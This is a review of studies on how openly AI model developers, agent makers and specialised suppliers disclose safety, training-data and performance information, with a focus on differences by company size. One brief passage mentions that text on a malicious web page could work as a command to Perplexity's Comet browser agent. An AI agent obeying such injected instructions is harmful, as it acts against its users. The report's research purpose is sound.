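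The experts criticized even the leading companies on testing. None of the nine had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause serious harm, and almost none had an independent review of its safety tests. Outside testers examined some models before release, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid theirs, and other companies disclosed little about whether the testers were free to publish their findings. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to its own use of a model. It said the testing ended only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time.

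The index provides little evidence about small suppliers, because it includes companies mainly on the basis of how well their models rank. Size does not determine the order among the large, well-funded developers it covers, since Meta and Alibaba are enormous companies but score below Anthropic and OpenAI. None of the three most open companies in the Stanford index appears in this one, so it can't show whether developers that sell only to businesses are also more open about safety.

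### Promises and safety frameworks

Developers made public promises about safety before any law required it. In 2025, Wang and colleagues studied how well 16 companies had kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House under President Biden. The evidence was weakest for the promise to protect model weights, the files needed to copy a model. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing about how they were protecting them. A year later, 8 of the 13 developers in the Stanford index described their security measures. The two groups of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues say that some developers disclosed this information in response to the index's request. The index's specific questions may therefore have led to more disclosure than the general promise to the government did.

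The next promises came after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies, when twelve companies published safety frameworks of the kind that the three state laws require from large developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, compares these frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It uses 65 weighted criteria covering how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

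Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because the companies are being compared with aviation, which has had decades to develop its methods. For a fairer target, the researchers took the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all of these practices would score 54%, three times the median.

The frameworks are also vague about what companies would do after a dangerous result. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and all 12 companies scored below 25% on saying how much risk they would accept. This vagueness limits what the new laws can achieve. California can fine a large developer that violates its own framework, but a violation would be hard to prove if the developer had promised only to consider a pause.

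The companies also scored poorly on internal responsibility. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior officer in charge of risk, while the median score was zero. Microsoft scored 25%, the same as Cohere, a Canadian start-up with far fewer staff. The highest and lowest overall scores both went to start-ups, so a company's resources don't determine how good its framework is.

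The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had updated and expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It also reported that all but xAI had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold, and that some now made a pause depend on what their competitors did. The experts penalised them for this. A count of published documents would have shown only the improvement. The institute took its criteria for frameworks from SaferAI and consulted SaferAI's evidence, so similar findings from the two are not fully independent.

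### The EU code and the German benchmark

Developers that signed the EU's code of practice scored 11.2 points higher in the Stanford index than those that hadn't, mostly because they published more about the use of their models, such as usage policies. The table of averages shows that the gap falls to about four points without IBM. Signing probably didn't cause the gap, because the code came out in July 2025, after scoring had begun. Companies that already published more may have been more willing to sign. Mistral scored 18 despite signing the whole code, and AI21 Labs scored 66 without signing.

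*MÖVE* (2026), a German project that tests language models for the country's public bodies, covers 39 models from 13 providers. Its transparency part scores models against the code's requirements, using 21 questions worth up to 42 points in total. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) explains that the questions come from the code's transparency chapter and documentation form, and that the answers come only from the providers' websites, model cards and technical papers. The project publishes the reason and source for every score, so a city choosing a model can check the scores.

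Scores ranged from 18 to 38, with an average of 26.9, or 64% of the maximum. This is much higher than the Stanford average, but the German questions cover more basic facts, and the project scores individual models, including small open ones that are not the flagships of large companies. The higher average therefore doesn't show that public bodies have more open suppliers. A company can also look open or secretive depending on which of its products the researchers choose. OpenAI's two open models, for instance, earned 31 of the 42 points, or 74%, while its closed flagship earned 35 of 100 in the Stanford index.

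One of the project's seven groups of questions is about whether the provider has endorsed the code, so signatories gain points just by signing. These scores therefore aren't an independent test of whether signatories are more open.

Apertus 70B, which the Swiss AI initiative designed with the EU AI Act in mind, scored highest. The Stanford index leaves out developers that are not companies, so it doesn't include Apertus. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes how a Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code of a national model. Mozilla also looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the accepted definition of open-source AI requires. A public body without competitors or shareholders can disclose what companies treat as secrets, which again suggests that commercial incentives limit disclosure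 more than technical difficulty does.

### Published information and actual safety

A developer gets the same point for publishing a bad test result as for a good one. IBM earned the point for risk evaluation by listing scores for seven kinds of harm, including 0.85 for discrimination, where a higher score is better. That score doesn't show whether the model treats men's and women's CVs alike, so the recruitment company has to find that out for itself.

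A company can also be more open than another but behave worse. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta has a better grade than Z.ai and Alibaba for information sharing but a worse one for current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, incidents and military use. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't disclose its good ones, and that it has to assume official reports are true. A developer that reports its own failures could even get a lower grade, because it gives the experts more to criticise.

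The other large gap is what developers tell their customers privately, which a search of public documents can't show. One company turned down the Stanford researchers because it thought this kind of transparency unsuitable for a firm that sells to other businesses. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs also sell to businesses and do publish such information, but that doesn't show what other developers' customers receive.

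This gap could widen as the EU's rules take effect. The documents that model developers must give to companies building on their models are private, and the code only encourages developers to consider publishing them. A developer could therefore give its customers far better information without raising its score in an index of public documents.

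## Scores of what specialised and downstream suppliers publish

The indexes of model developers leave out most companies that sell finished AI products. Researchers have studied those companies market by market, most thoroughly in medicine. These suppliers usually explain what a product is for, but many publish no evidence of how well it works.

### Fact sheets for American local governments

The GovAI Coalition, which US state and local governments formed in 2023, has grown to more than 600 public bodies. Vendors that want to join the coalition or sell to its members have to fill in its AI fact sheet, and the coalition keeps a public register of completed ones. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 fact sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, including some that were not public.

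They count 23 questions, each with an open text box for the answer. The template on the city of San José's website, the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, has 22, besides the names of the vendor and the system:

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| The product | Summary; purpose and settings; intended field of use; type of model; inputs and outputs |
| Data and testing | Training data, and whether the vendor obtained it legally; test data and conditions; performance measures and current results; any study of bias or accuracy, by the vendor or an independent party |
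| Limits | Known biases; treatment of unusual cases; conditions in which the product works well; conditions in which it works badly, and its likely errors |
| Use and oversight | Updates; explanation of results; monitoring and human correction; management of bias; ways for the agency to report problems; accessibility for people with disabilities |
| Rules and policies | Relevant local or industry regulations; data protection frameworks and certificates; the vendor's responsible AI strategy |

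Two of the researchers scored the answers with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit. A vendor got 1 for little or no relevant information, 2 for partial information and 3 for substantive information. Vendors did best on intended use and its limits, where 16 of the 39 scored 3. On training data, 22 scored 1, ten scored 2 and seven scored 3. Twenty-one of the fact sheets gave no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned a performance measure. When asked about their responsible AI strategy, many vendors left the box blank, gave a broken link or wrote that their procedures were still in progress.

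One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A buyer can't tell from this what the test covered, how many questions it had or who judged the answers. If the product got 45 out of 50 questions right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%, whereas if it got 4,500 out of 5,000 right, the range would be 89% to 91%. Neither test would show how well the product handles questions in Spanish unless the vendor had included some.

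Another vendor wrote that its training data were "collected with proprietary methods". The buyer doesn't know whose data they are, so it can't judge which residents the product might serve badly. A vendor of software for reviewing permit applications gave a better answer, saying it had used "historical project files shared by the permitting departments of municipalities". The researchers gave answers like this a 2. A small town can see what kind of data the vendor used, but not whether any of the files came from similar places.

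Several vendors answered the question about performance with business results, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time. Buyers want to know this too, but it doesn't show whether the reports are accurate. None of the vendors that gave test results had used a public dataset, so an agency would have had trouble comparing two products.

A good answer can be short. Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems* includes sample answers, adapted from an IBM example, for a fictitious company whose product classifies sounds. In a few lines, the company names its dataset, says how it split the data between training and testing, and gives three performance figures. It also says that most of the recordings are of voices and music and that it hasn't evaluated the bias this might cause. But even in this example, the company offers the results of an outside study only on request.

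All 39 vendors had chosen to take part in a disclosure initiative, so other vendors may well publish less. The coalition's review mainly checks that the answers are complete, so a vague answer can pass. In their answers, some vendors shifted responsibility to the companies whose models they had built on. Vendors said in interviews that those companies often hadn't given them the information.

### Agents built on other companies' models

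An AI agent carries out a task in several steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that developers gave plenty of information about what their agents could do but little about safety. The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), reached much the same conclusion. The researchers looked for 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. Eight of the facts concerned safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. They found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and they found outside safety testing for only three, all made by OpenAI or Anthropic.

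Four products, two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic and Google, had a system card that covered the agent and not just the model inside it. None of the other agents had one, though nearly all of them run on these three companies' models. Documents about the underlying model didn't count, so a company that built on Claude couldn't rely on Anthropic's system card. This seems right, because the tools and permissions that a company adds can create risks that the model's developer had no chance to test for.

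Perplexity, for example, had published research on defending against malicious instructions in web pages, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety tests of its Comet browser. Security researchers had shown that text on a malicious page could work as a command to the browser.

Companies that sell agents to businesses tend to offer certificates instead of test results. HubSpot, whose agents use OpenAI's models, lists its compliance with data security and privacy standards and reports that an outside firm tested its defences against intruders, but does not disclose the methods or results. All but five of the 30 agents had a compliance standard on record. Such certificates are much less useful to a customer that wants to know how often an agent makes mistakes, such as sending the wrong email, than to one worried about a data leak.

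Agents for businesses lacked 66% of the safety information, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Lack of money can't be the main reason, since the business group includes products from Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP. It also includes products from Google and OpenAI, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate model developers from companies that build on their models. Some model developers also publish little. The researchers found only one of the eight safety facts for the agent from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer.

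A company can also be more open about its models than about its products. IBM scored highest in the Stanford index of model developers, but its agent platform was one of four products for which Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop an agent. This is only one fact out of 45, but a customer would want to know it.

The index included only products that attracted wide public interest or came from a developer that was prominent or worth at least $1 billion. The researchers excluded agents built for a single field, such as legal analysis, so the index is no guide to companies like the 20-person recruitment firm. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products. Such comments raised scores considerably in the Stanford index, so this index may record less than companies would have disclosed if more of them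 had responded substantively.

### Medical imaging products in Europe

Medical AI is the best-studied market of specialised suppliers, and radiology has the most products. Manufacturers need a CE mark to sell a device in the EU. They have to supply clinical evidence to get one, but the EU doesn't publish that evidence, so researchers count papers in scientific journals instead.

*Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) examined 173 CE-marked products from 90 vendors that were on the market in March 2023. Of these, 66% had at least one supporting peer-reviewed paper, whereas an earlier review had found papers for 36 of 100 products in 2020. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share rose from 39% to 81%, which implies that only about half of the 88 newer products had a paper. A young company can therefore look secretive because it hasn't had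 time to publish.

Most of the papers examined whether the software reads images accurately. Only 31% of the products had evidence on anything further, such as whether doctors make better diagnoses with it, whether patients do better or whether hospitals save money. Of the 421 papers the researchers added to the earlier review, 45% came from teams independent of the vendor. Only 16% reported prospective studies, in which researchers plan the study before collecting patients' data. Antonissen and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is dated and mention two major trials of breast screening software that came out after their search.

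Hospitals may lack much of the information they need about a product even when there is a paper on it. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) scored the public documents on 14 radiology products in a medium-to-high risk class against 55 questions, with one point for full information and half a point for partial information. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. Nearly all the products had a full account of their intended use, but the researchers found nothing about the training data for seven. Only five had any results on how performance differed between patient groups. Only one vendor discussed the harm that a wrong result might do, and none explained how it monitored its product for bias.

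The products with scientific papers scored between 22.7% and 60.9%, and the four without scored between 6.4% and 11.8%. Most of what these vendors disclose therefore seems to come from journal papers, probably because editors and reviewers require details that a company would leave off its website. The vendors' websites may contain a little more than the study found, since one researcher did the scoring and spent at most ten minutes on each site, though a hospital buyer might not spend much longer.

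In January 2023, the EU's device database listed only four of the 14 products, with no information on how the vendors had designed or tested them. A later study, *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, still describes the database as unfilled and recommends the American one as a better example.

### Devices cleared in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the medical devices it authorises, so researchers can study official documents as well as journal articles. These summaries often contain little detail. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that they gave no demographic information about the patients in the tests for 95.5% of devices, and no assessment of bias for 91.3%.

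Summaries of more recent devices are only somewhat better. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, the agency authorised 168 such devices in 2024, then a record. Only 15.5% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests. Fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for both sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software correctly flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. A buyer needs both figures, because software that flags every patient has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

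*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports outcome tests for only three of the AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. The researchers searched a medical database for outcome studies and looked for trials linked from the official summaries. Their automated search could have missed some studies, but even 5% of devices would have such evidence only if it had missed dozens. This test is much stricter than the one used to find that 31% of European products had higher-level evidence, because that figure includes products that had only been shown to help doctors read images.

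A vendor may have told the FDA more than the summary contains, and hospitals can ask for more before they buy. Still, the American experience suggests that having a public register does not guarantee informative entries.

### Veterinary software

Some veterinary products do the same work as medical imaging software, but in North America their vendors don't need federal approval before selling them. *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* (Brundage, 2026) searched conference exhibitor lists, business directories, app stores and the web in November 2025 and found 71 AI products for animal care. The study checked their public documents for 25 pieces of information, such as the size of the training data, test results and known limitations. The average score was 6.4%, and 45 of the 71 vendors disclosed none of the 25.

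Seven of the 19 imaging products had evidence of validation, either in a journal or from the vendor's own tests. Only one of the 47 products that write clinical notes or generate other text had such evidence. Many of these 47 probably run on general-purpose language models, though the study did not set out to compare suppliers on that basis.

The seven veterinary imaging products amount to 37%, compared with the 66% of CE-marked radiology products that had a peer-reviewed paper. The gap would probably be wider if both studies had counted only peer-reviewed papers. Regulation may be one reason for it, since a manufacturer that has had to collect clinical evidence for a CE mark can publish it at little extra cost. But human radiology also has more researchers, more research money and larger customers, and no one has separated these effects.

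Brundage gave vendors no credit for claims such as "world-class accuracy", and usually none for a percentage without a sample size or a reference to a study. The audit also excluded any document that a vet could obtain only by contacting the vendor.

### Software for schools

In *Opening the Book*, Quay-de la Vallee, Badurak and Thakur, who work with CDT, set out a rubric with eight elements of transparency for AI products in schools. CDT also published the rubric for the local government fact sheets. According to a news digest, *8-part rubric for wiser school choices on AI edtech*, CDT evaluated more than 100 education companies and found significant gaps in what they disclosed about how they develop, test and govern their products. According to Route Fifty's *New tool aims to help schools vet AI tech in education* (2025), the rubric is based on public information, so it also misses what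 suppliers tell a school district during a purchase.

A smaller study of the websites of 20 generative AI tools for teachers found that none disclosed where the tool's training data came from, according to the summary in OwnYourAI's *Hard to find, harder to understand*. Some of the companies behind these tools may not have known, if they used a model from a developer that kept its data secret.

EdReports (2026) found that education suppliers often cite research done before they added AI to an established product. A simple count of documents would miss this problem. For example, a reading programme might have an excellent trial from 2019 but a new AI tutor that no one has tested. The supplier's claim about the trial would be true, but a school could easily assume that the trial covered the tutor.

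More disclosure doesn't guarantee a fairer product. Georgetown Law's *AI in Colorado EdTech* (2025) found that several companies gave the public clear information about their AI products, including apparent limitations. But the reviewers also tested products themselves and found that some might discriminate against certain groups of students.

### Documentation of adapted models

A specialised supplier may start from a model that someone has already adapted. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the model cards of adapted models with those of the models they were adapted from on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. The adapted model's card was on average about 5,000 characters shorter, or roughly half the length. About 30% of adapted models had cards whose wording suggested that software had generated them.

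A shorter card would do little harm if it pointed readers to the original model, but *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 29.6% of 1.9 million models on the site named a base model, and only 7.1% named their training datasets in the standard field. Some of the other models have no base model to name, so the first figure makes the gap look larger than it is. The study also followed a smaller set of datasets and models into the applications built on them. In that set, 18% of the models and 67% of the applications had no README file, which is where a description usually goes. Many of these applications are probably hobby projects, so commercial products may be better documented.

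Restrictions on use disappear even more often. Some model licences forbid uses such as surveillance. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that applications using models with such licences kept the same kind of licence in only 4.2% of cases. The developer's ban may still be legally binding, but someone who reads only the application's licence wouldn't know about it.

Safety information is generally scarce on the site. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) tried to fill in a standard list of components and properties for about 98,000 models, and found technical limitations for 17% and a safety risk assessment for 10%. It found no intended use for any model, which is implausible and suggests that the method missed some of what the cards contained.

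*Learning From the Best* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the model cards of the 1,000 most downloaded models scored higher for documentation than those of the 1,000 least downloaded. This fits the theory that suppliers with more users have more reason to disclose, but it would also fit the theory that better documentation leads to more downloads, because people choose models they can understand.

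### Evidence on company size

None of these studies compares small and large suppliers of the same kind of product. The table lists what each main study records and what a reader can infer from it.

| Study | What it records | What a reader can infer about size |
|---|---|---|
| Kuehnert and colleagues, fact sheets | Staff numbers for the employers of nine vendor interviewees, but not for the 39 fact sheets | Eight of the nine worked at firms with 50 people or fewer, so many of the other vendors may be small too |
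| Staufer and colleagues, agents | The developer's market value, as one way to qualify for the index | Several very large companies publish no safety tests of their agents |
| Antonissen and colleagues, radiology | The number of vendors and products | Vendors average fewer than two products each, but a vendor with one AI product may be a large company |
| Fehr and colleagues, radiology | Vendors' names and countries | Large companies don't have the highest scores |
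| Brundage, veterinary products | The type of product | Little, since the search covered both start-ups and established companies |

The study by Fehr and colleagues shows that a small supplier can disclose more than a large one. Vara, a small German company that makes breast screening software, came first. Siemens Healthineers, one of the world's largest makers of medical equipment, was not among the top three, and SenseTime, a large Chinese AI company, made the two products with the lowest scores. However, the third-lowest score went to Quibim, a small Spanish company, and the study's 14 products are too few to show whether small suppliers usually disclose more than large ones.

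A company's place in the supply chain seems to affect what it discloses about its agents more than its size does. SAP and Salesforce have far more staff than Anthropic, but only Anthropic had published a system card for its agent. Anthropic already had a team that tests models and writes system cards, so it could cover the agent with modest extra work. A company that rents its model would have to build that capacity from scratch.

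### Differences from model developers

The percentages in these studies are not comparable with scores in the Stanford index, because each group of researchers wrote its own questions. It makes more sense to compare which subjects suppliers leave out. Model developers and the companies that rent their models both disclose little about training data, but for different reasons. Developers know what data they used and mostly choose not to say, while a company that rents a model can describe only the data it added.

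Developers that sell only to businesses did best in the Stanford index, but agents for businesses had the worst safety documentation, so business customers' questions don't fully explain the developers' high scores. The agents' makers may answer such questions privately, or their customers may ask mostly about data security, for which a certificate is enough.

The clearest difference is in performance results. Nearly all the model developers in the Stanford index published tests of what their models could do, but only 18 of the 39 local government vendors published any performance results. Model developers can use well-known public tests, which outsiders would run if the developers didn't. Most specialised products have no such test, so a vendor has to design one, and publishing a poor result would reveal a weakness that outsiders, including competitors, didn't know about. But a vendor can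 test its own product without the model developer's help, as in the recruitment company's bias test, and could publish the result.

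## Interviews and surveys on why suppliers disclose or hold back

Published documents can show that a supplier left a question unanswered but not why, so researchers have asked some suppliers directly. The suppliers' reasons are mostly believable, but nearly all come from companies that had already agreed to disclose something, and the studies that compare companies by size include few small suppliers.

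### Vendors to American local governments

Kuehnert and colleagues scored fact sheets from the GovAI Coalition and also interviewed 19 people who write, request or read them. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Ten interviewees worked for public bodies, in jobs such as privacy officer, IT director and procurement specialist. Nine worked for vendors, mostly as executives. Of those nine, one was the only person in the company, two worked at firms with 2 to 10 staff, five at firms with 11 to 50, and one at a firm with 51 to 200. Two pairs of vendor interviewees worked on the same kind of product at firms of the same size, so the nine may represent only seven companies.

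The vendors disclosed mainly to attract customers. The coalition's register of completed fact sheets is public and searchable, so a fact sheet may be the first thing a city reads about a product. The interviewee from the one-person company wanted "any exposure, especially for small companies", and a marketing lead wanted more room to show how the firm's product differed from its competitors'.

Vendors and officials also hoped that the fact sheet would start a longer relationship. The interviewee from the one-person company said that vendors who share more get better opportunities with state and local governments. A privacy specialist at a large city described a vendor that gave imperfect but sincere answers because it trusted that the city wasn't trying to catch it out. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that a fact sheet works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. That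 is probably right for a city with the staff to ask follow-up questions, but a small town may never follow up on the fact sheet.

Officials want different information from vendors. A finance specialist at a small city cared only about how the AI solves the problem, not how it works. An AI programme manager elsewhere did want to know how it works, and said they were always thinking about training data. A vendor that writes one public document for both readers has good reason to lead with the benefits. Fact sheets often contain too little information to assess a product, so officials often rely on security certificates instead, but no comparable certificates exist for bias or model behaviour.

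### Fear of rivals

Vendors worried that competitors would read their written answers to agencies. American freedom-of-information laws let anyone request documents that a public body holds, so vendors treated those answers as public. The same interviewee who praised sharing warned that a vendor's answers "could get right into your competitor's hands". The interviewee from the largest firm would leave out the firm's methods because "that's our edge".

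According to Kuehnert and colleagues, vendors regarded their prompts, internal rules of thumb and ways of adapting a model as core assets. These may be most of what a small company owns if it rents its model, and a rival renting the same model could copy them quickly. But fear of copying is a better explanation for withholding methods than for withholding results. The recruitment company, for example, could publish its product's accuracy and describe the test without revealing its prompts.

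Small firms without lawyers or compliance staff worried most about this. Freedom-of-information laws commonly exempt trade secrets, and a large company can ask its lawyers which parts of an answer qualify. Without that advice, a firm of ten people may find it safer to give a vague answer.

A supplier might put less in writing for a city than for a bank, even though the city's residents have more claim to know. A bank can sign a confidentiality agreement and receive a full set of test results, whereas a city may have to release whatever it receives. The economic models leave out this difference between public and private customers.

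### Information that vendors don't have

Vendors leave other gaps because they don't have the information. Those that had built on GPT-4 or another developer's model told Kuehnert and colleagues that they couldn't say what data the developer had used, what licences covered it or how the model worked inside. The questions on the fact sheet make sense only for a company that can see the whole system. Some vendors marked the limits of their responsibility by writing that performance depends on the customer's data, prompts or setting. Others presented themselves as integrators rather than creators. Several suggested adding standard entries for the common models, because "everyone is using GPT". This would save each vendor from looking up the same facts, but the entries could include only what the developers disclose.

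Not every gap in a fact sheet is the model developer's fault, however. The table applies the distinction to the recruitment company.

| Subject of the question | Can the company answer? | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Data used to train the rented model | Only as far as the developer has told it | Lack of information |
| Data the company added | Yes | Rivals, or promises of confidentiality to clients |
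| Accuracy and bias when ranking CVs | Yes, after testing | Cost of the tests, or poor results |
| Prompts and scoring rules | Yes | Rivals |

Some developers think that someone else should deal with possible harms, even though they have the information and don't want to hide it. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, open-source projects and universities. The engineers often didn't think the questions in guidelines on responsible AI were theirs to answer. Each built one part of a larger product, and expected whoever came before or after them in the chain to consider the harm it might do.

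Giving these engineers more information wouldn't change that attitude. A model developer may leave bias tests on CVs to the recruitment company because it can't foresee every use of its model, while the recruitment company may leave them to the developer because the developer trained the model. Both reasons are understandable, but if each company leaves the tests to the other, nobody runs them. A law can at least assign the responsibility. The EU AI Act, for example, makes the downstream provider responsible for the conformity assessment.

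### What users, builders and policymakers want

Suppliers also respond to what their audience asks for. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) asked what different groups want to know about generative AI and whether they can get it. They surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026: 250 end-users, 94 builders (people who develop AI or put it into products) and 56 people who work in or advise on AI policy. They recruited 290 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 110 through their own contacts. More than two thirds lived in the United States or South Africa.

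Respondents rated the importance of 13 features, such as source citations, training-data information and independent audits, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then said whether a generative AI tool they had used provided each one. Smith and colleagues converted the importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance of the 13 features | 82 | 84 | 83 |
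| Average share saying a feature was available | 47% | 65% | 60% |
| Say current practices reflect their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Know of or have used model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |

All three groups wanted much the same things, above all accurate output and protection of their data, but end-users found far less of what they wanted. Smith and colleagues subtract availability from importance to get a gap, which is about 35 points for end-users and just under 20 for builders. Importance and availability are different kinds of quantity, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, so the size of a gap means little by itself. For example, if everyone rated a feature's importance 4 out of 5, which converts to 75 points, and three quarters of them had the feature, the gap would be zero even though a quarter went without.

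Every group reported large gaps in information about training data and about how confident the model is in an answer. Some of the other gaps may arise because users don't look where suppliers publish the information. For example, 80% of builders said privacy information was available, but only 66% of end-users did, although many people in the two groups presumably use the same products.

Respondents could rate every feature as important, and all 13 scored about 4 or higher in every group, so a question that made people choose is more informative. Builders imagined that their team was comparing models for a customer chatbot, and picked the three kinds of transparency they would find most useful. Everyday explanations of the model's answers were chosen by 55%, confidence levels by 48%, training-data information by 31%, comparative evaluations by 19% and independent audits by 13%. If real buyers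 have similar preferences, paying for an audit will win a developer few customers.

The scenario may understate the demand for audits, though, because it had builders look for the model that would give customers "the best and most trustworthy answer", which favours features that customers see. A company that needs evidence for a legal file on recruitment software would probably choose differently. Smith and colleagues also don't break the answers down by company size.

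### Company size in the G7 reports

The best-known comparison by size comes from reports on how organisations follow the G7's 2023 code of conduct for developing advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has collected these reports since February 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that organisations volunteer to report, answer 39 questions in seven sections, and decide how much detail to give and whether to write about one model or the whole company. Topics include testing, security, incident management and the labelling of AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers without assessing them.

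The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* examined reports from 20 organisations and concluded that larger technology firms tend to have more advanced practices, particularly for assessing risks to society as a whole. Smaller developers concentrate on specific risks and share information directly in their contracts with clients, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025).

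At most six of those 20 reports came from organisations with fewer than 250 staff. The next table uses the list of reports in an annex by Bogen and colleagues, which runs to late November 2025. The last column counts the organisations where University of Tokyo researchers had interviewed staff by July 2025, as listed in *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema Lab, University of Tokyo, 2025).

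| Staff | Reports | Average pages | Shortest and longest | Interviewed in the Tokyo study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 or more | 18 | 22.5 | 10 and 60 | 12 |
| 50 to 249 | 3 | 17 | 10 and 27 | 0 |
| 10 to 49 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Fewer than 10 | 3 | 14.7 | 9 and 22 | 0 |

No organisation of the recruitment company's size had submitted a report. The six smaller organisations are also a mixed group, including a Korean preparatory school and a German consultancy that mostly described how it advises clients. These reports can't show how a small supplier of AI products compares with a large one, though the OECD's conclusion may well be true.

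A report's length doesn't indicate its quality either. Anthropic's report has 10 pages, while KYP.ai, a medium-sized German company, wrote 27. Bogen and colleagues found that large companies often linked to existing public documents, whereas smaller ones tended to answer in the report itself. Smaller developers wrote in detail about testing and risk assessment but said little about who was responsible for what. This might be a weakness, or it might be that a firm of eight people doesn't need a committee to oversee this work. Likewise, a company with one narrow product has less reason than OpenAI to assess risks to society.

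The OECD found the same ambiguity outside AI. Large companies were more likely than smaller ones to report checking their business for harm to people and the environment. The OECD suggests that smaller companies may check less, or may check without reporting it, partly because some reporting duties exempt them.

Bogen and colleagues describe small firms whose detailed G7 reports cited several standards, apparently to seem more mature than their size would suggest. Other reports mixed substance with promotion. But small firms often lacked staff time and knowledge of policy, and those in narrow markets could see little of what their own suppliers did. Some specialised firms thought the exercise was meant for model developers.

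Who gets the information also depends on the type of customer. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an early look at the first 19 G7 reports, found that companies that serve consumers frequently publish model cards and similar documents, while those that sell to businesses often give such information to clients privately. This seems to contradict the Stanford index, in which the developers that sell only to businesses published the most. The likely reason is that the index covers only model developers, while the G7 reports also came from telecoms operators and IT service firms. The recruitment company is more like those firms than like a model developer.

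The OECD has since revised the questionnaire to attract more kinds of organisation. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the next analysis will cover reports received by 1 September 2026. If more small suppliers take part, the comparison by size could improve.

### Large samples of large companies

*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, has a much bigger dataset but a similar limitation. A language model searched the public documents of 2,972 companies for answers to a questionnaire on AI, and analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample. Companies could also correct and add to the results. About 44% said publicly that they had an AI strategy, but only 12% reported a policy requiring human oversight of AI systems, and 72% did not report any kind of AI impact assessment.

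The researchers ranked companies within each sector by market value and number of staff, and favoured the largest. Most of the companies use AI in their work rather than sell it, so the figures describe the recruitment company's potential clients better than its competitors. The figures also suggest that having plenty of staff doesn't lead a company to publish details. In a foreword, a UNESCO official writes that start-ups and small firms often face steep constraints in adopting responsible practices. That is plausible, but a sample of large companies can't test it.

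In November 2024 the UK government opened a consultation on *AI Management Essentials*, a self-assessment tool meant mainly for small firms and start-ups that struggle to navigate existing standards. Such a tool could help the recruitment company get its procedures in order, but it wouldn't give the bank outside evidence that the company follows them.

### Stated reasons and economic theory

The economic models attribute silence partly to the cost of disclosure. The interviews support this but suggest that the cost depends on more than a company's size. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) draws on interviews at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report under the G7 code, usually with the people who had written the answers. Some organisations only had to rearrange information that was already public. Others had to collect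 new data, and several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to the departments concerned. A company's first public report therefore takes the most work, and later ones can reuse its material. This favours large developers that already publish system cards. The recruitment company has fewer departments to persuade, but it may not have anyone to write the first report.

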